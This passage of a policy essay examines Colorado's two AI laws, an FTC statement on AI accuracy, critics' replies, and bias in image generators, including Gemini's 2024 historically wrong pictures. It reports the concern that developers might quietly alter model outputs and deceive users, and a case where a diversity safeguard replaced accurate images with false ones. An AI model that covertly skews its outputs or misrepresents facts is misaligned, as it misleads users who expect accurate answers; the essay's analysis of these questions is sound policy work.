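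### Colorado's two laws

Colorado enacted its first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Developers and the companies using their systems had to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Companies using the systems also had to write a risk management policy, assess each system's likely effects and tell people when a system would help decide their case.

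Colorado's law never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and in April the AI company xAI sued to block it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate, and that a court then temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. In May 2026 the state replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

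Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) compares the two:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | New duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Existing state discrimination law applies |
| Risk policy and impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Notice before an important decision | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, and a chance to correct data | Data on request, correction and human review |

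The Commission acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but says that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". It mainly objects that a developer could be held liable for discrimination that arises when a customer uses its model, and might quietly change the model's outputs to protect itself. But the new law shields developers from liability for uses they did not intend, and it divides fault between developer and customer according to their responsibility.

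Neither law required companies to equalise their results or change an accurate score. A lender worried about a gap in approvals could find better data, choose a fairer model that predicts equally well, or add points to one group's scores. Only adding points clearly fits the Commission's theory. Under the 2024 law, widening an applicant pool to increase diversity also did not count as algorithmic discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Such recruitment changes who applies but need not change how a model scores applicants.

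Still, a company could choose the wrong remedy. If a regulator can see a gap between groups but cannot easily check calibration, the company's cheapest protection may be to shrink the gap, whether or not the scores were right. The Commission's worry is therefore plausible as a prediction about incentives, but the Commission would need evidence about what companies do before it could find that the law makes them deceive people.

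### Is there a documented case?

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, objects that the Commission's statement cites no instance of a company deceiving a user while trying to comply with civil rights protections or a state AI law. The only state AI law the statement names had not taken effect.

This is a strong objection to the claim that state laws are already causing deception, but it is weaker evidence that companies never make such corrections, because companies rarely publish enough about their models for anyone to tell.

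The groups also argue that discrimination is a kind of inaccuracy. The Lawyers' Committee imagines a system that approves white tenants and rejects Black tenants in similar circumstances, and says it would be bizarre to call a company deceptive for fixing it. If the two sets of tenants are equally likely to pay their rent, the fix makes the system more accurate. The Attorney General of Massachusetts (2026), with 20 other attorneys general, cites the real case of a company that paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older job applicants. Removing a rule like that lets an employer consider qualified people whom the software would have rejected.

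But some of the replies go too far. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) says that debiasing makes systems "more accurate, not less", and the attorneys general say that changes made to comply with discrimination law do not reduce accuracy. Neither claim is true in general. Taking race out of the creatinine equation widened the gap between the groups' errors, and equalising false positive rates in Broward County would have meant jailing lower-risk people in place of riskier ones. The Lawyers' Committee adds that automated systems cannot reliably forecast human behaviour, but an unreliable forecast can still get worse, as the Employment Service's did when agencies adjusted the test scores.

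The National Consumer Law Center makes a better point about how much people trust AI. The Commission relied on a news report that 91% of users did not check the facts in answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The underlying study tracked only 11 of the 24 habits that Anthropic considers good practice, and it could not detect whether users checked an answer elsewhere or discarded it. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. The poll does not refute the Commission's premise, though, because people can distrust a system's answers and still expect it to try to be right.

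### Critics who share the concern

Two free-market think tanks agree that Colorado went too far but do not want the FTC to fix it. The Cato Institute argues that laws like Colorado's push developers to change or withhold lawful speech. It also objects that the Commission would have to decide which answers are true and which are ideological. The Commission's earlier cases involved companies that charged hidden fees or claimed without evidence that a product prevented disease. Cato contrasts that conduct with the slogans the statement cites, such as xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as a "truth-seeking AI companion", which no experiment could confirm. It asks whether the Commission could also have punished Fox News for calling itself "Fair & Balanced".

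Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, distinguish between a state that imposes a viewpoint on a model and a company that chooses one. They think the Constitution's free speech guarantee protects the company's choice. They argue that officials enforcing the policy would have to compare each company's stated aims with its model's code and answers, and that a future administration could use the same power against different views.

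These objections apply more strongly to a chatbot's essay on immigration than to a credit score, because a lender can compare predicted defaults with actual ones without settling any political question. The new Colorado law also concerns automated decisions about people and mostly requires disclosure and review, but Cato describes it as if it dictated how developers train their models or add caveats to the models' answers.

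The Commission's own disclosure rule also weakens its case for overriding state law. Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that a company could obey both Colorado and the Commission by telling users what it had done. That leaves the Commission arguing that the state law obstructs the purposes of the federal one. Andrew Ferguson, the Commission's chairman, called this kind of argument "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

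### What image generators draw

With image generators, researchers can test more directly whether a diversity safeguard suppresses accuracy, because they can compare the people in the pictures with employment statistics. The Lawyers' Committee cites a 2023 Bloomberg comparison in which Nicoletti and Bass had the image generator Stable Diffusion make hundreds of pictures for each of 14 jobs. Women made up about 3% of the judges it pictured, compared with 34% of real US judges. About 70% of the fast-food workers it pictured had darker skin, although about 70% of US fast-food workers were white.

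In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues compared images from three generators with US employment figures. The images partly reflected the real differences between occupations, but all three generators under-represented marginalised groups relative to those figures.

The comparisons are rough because researchers have to judge sex and race from a picture, darker skin is not equivalent to a census category, and the prompts did not specify the United States. But these problems could not easily explain a gap of 31 percentage points for judges. Both studies tested generators that are now several years old, so their figures may not describe current ones.

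A generator can exaggerate a difference between groups because it aims for the most likely picture. Suppose someone picks a US judge at random and checks whether a generated judge is of the same sex. If the generator always draws a man, it will match 66% of the time. If it draws women 34% of the time, it will match only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), but it will show men and women in their true proportions. Correcting the 3% figure to 34% would therefore remove the statistical bias and lower the match rate from 65% to 55%. Whether that makes the generator more or less accurate depends on whether "accuracy" means matching individual judges or representing judges as a group, and Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the Commission has not clearly defined the term.

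### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's Gemini made the opposite mistake. In February 2024, users who asked it for German soldiers from 1943 got some pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founders produced similar errors. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people and said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

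Gemini is good evidence for part of the Commission's claim, because a safeguard against stereotypes replaced accurate pictures with false ones. But it is no evidence that state law was responsible. Google made the change itself, and Colorado did not enact its first AI law until three months later. That law would not have covered a picture of a soldier, because it applied to decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters.

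### The same instruction with four requests

Suppose a company instructs its generator to draw women as half of all people, whatever the user asks for. The table shows how this changes the error. The shares for judges before the instruction come from Bloomberg, and the other generated shares are invented.

| Request | True share of women | Drawn before | Drawn after | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
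| US judges today | 34% | 3% | 50% | 31 and 16 points |
| A trade in which few women work | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0 and 40 points |
| Signers of the Declaration of Independence | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 and 50 points |
| The crew of an imaginary starship | None exists | 20% | 50% | Undefined |

The instruction overshoots for judges but still roughly halves the error. For the trade and the signers, it adds an error where there was none. In general, raising a group's share from m to t reduces the error only if the true share is above the midpoint, (m + t)/2. For judges, the true share is 34%, above the midpoint of 26.5%. For the trade, it is 10%, well below the midpoint of 30%.

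A better safeguard would therefore use a different target for each request. For a typical present-day scene, it would aim for each group's real share of that occupation in that place. For a historical scene, it would follow the record, which may show who every person in the picture was. Nobody can measure the accuracy of an imaginary crew, so the company or the user has to choose its makeup on other grounds, such as variety or the needs of a story.

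Even for a typical scene, the company has to choose which population the pictures should reflect. When OpenAI introduced a diversity technique for its DALL·E 2 generator in July 2022, it wanted the people pictured to reflect the world's population whenever a prompt did not specify their race or sex. That aim is sensible for "a person walking a dog", but for "a judge in Denver" it could make the pictures less like the judges who work there, just as matching LinkedIn's whole membership would misrepresent the people qualified for a particular job.

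Many prompts leave unclear whether the user wants a historical scene or an invented one. Someone who asks for "a medieval king" may be illustrating a history lesson or designing a game character. The Commission's test of what the user would reasonably expect works better for that request than the executive order's phrase "truthful outputs", because a picture of an invented character can't be true or false. An image generator could ask which one the user wants before drawing.
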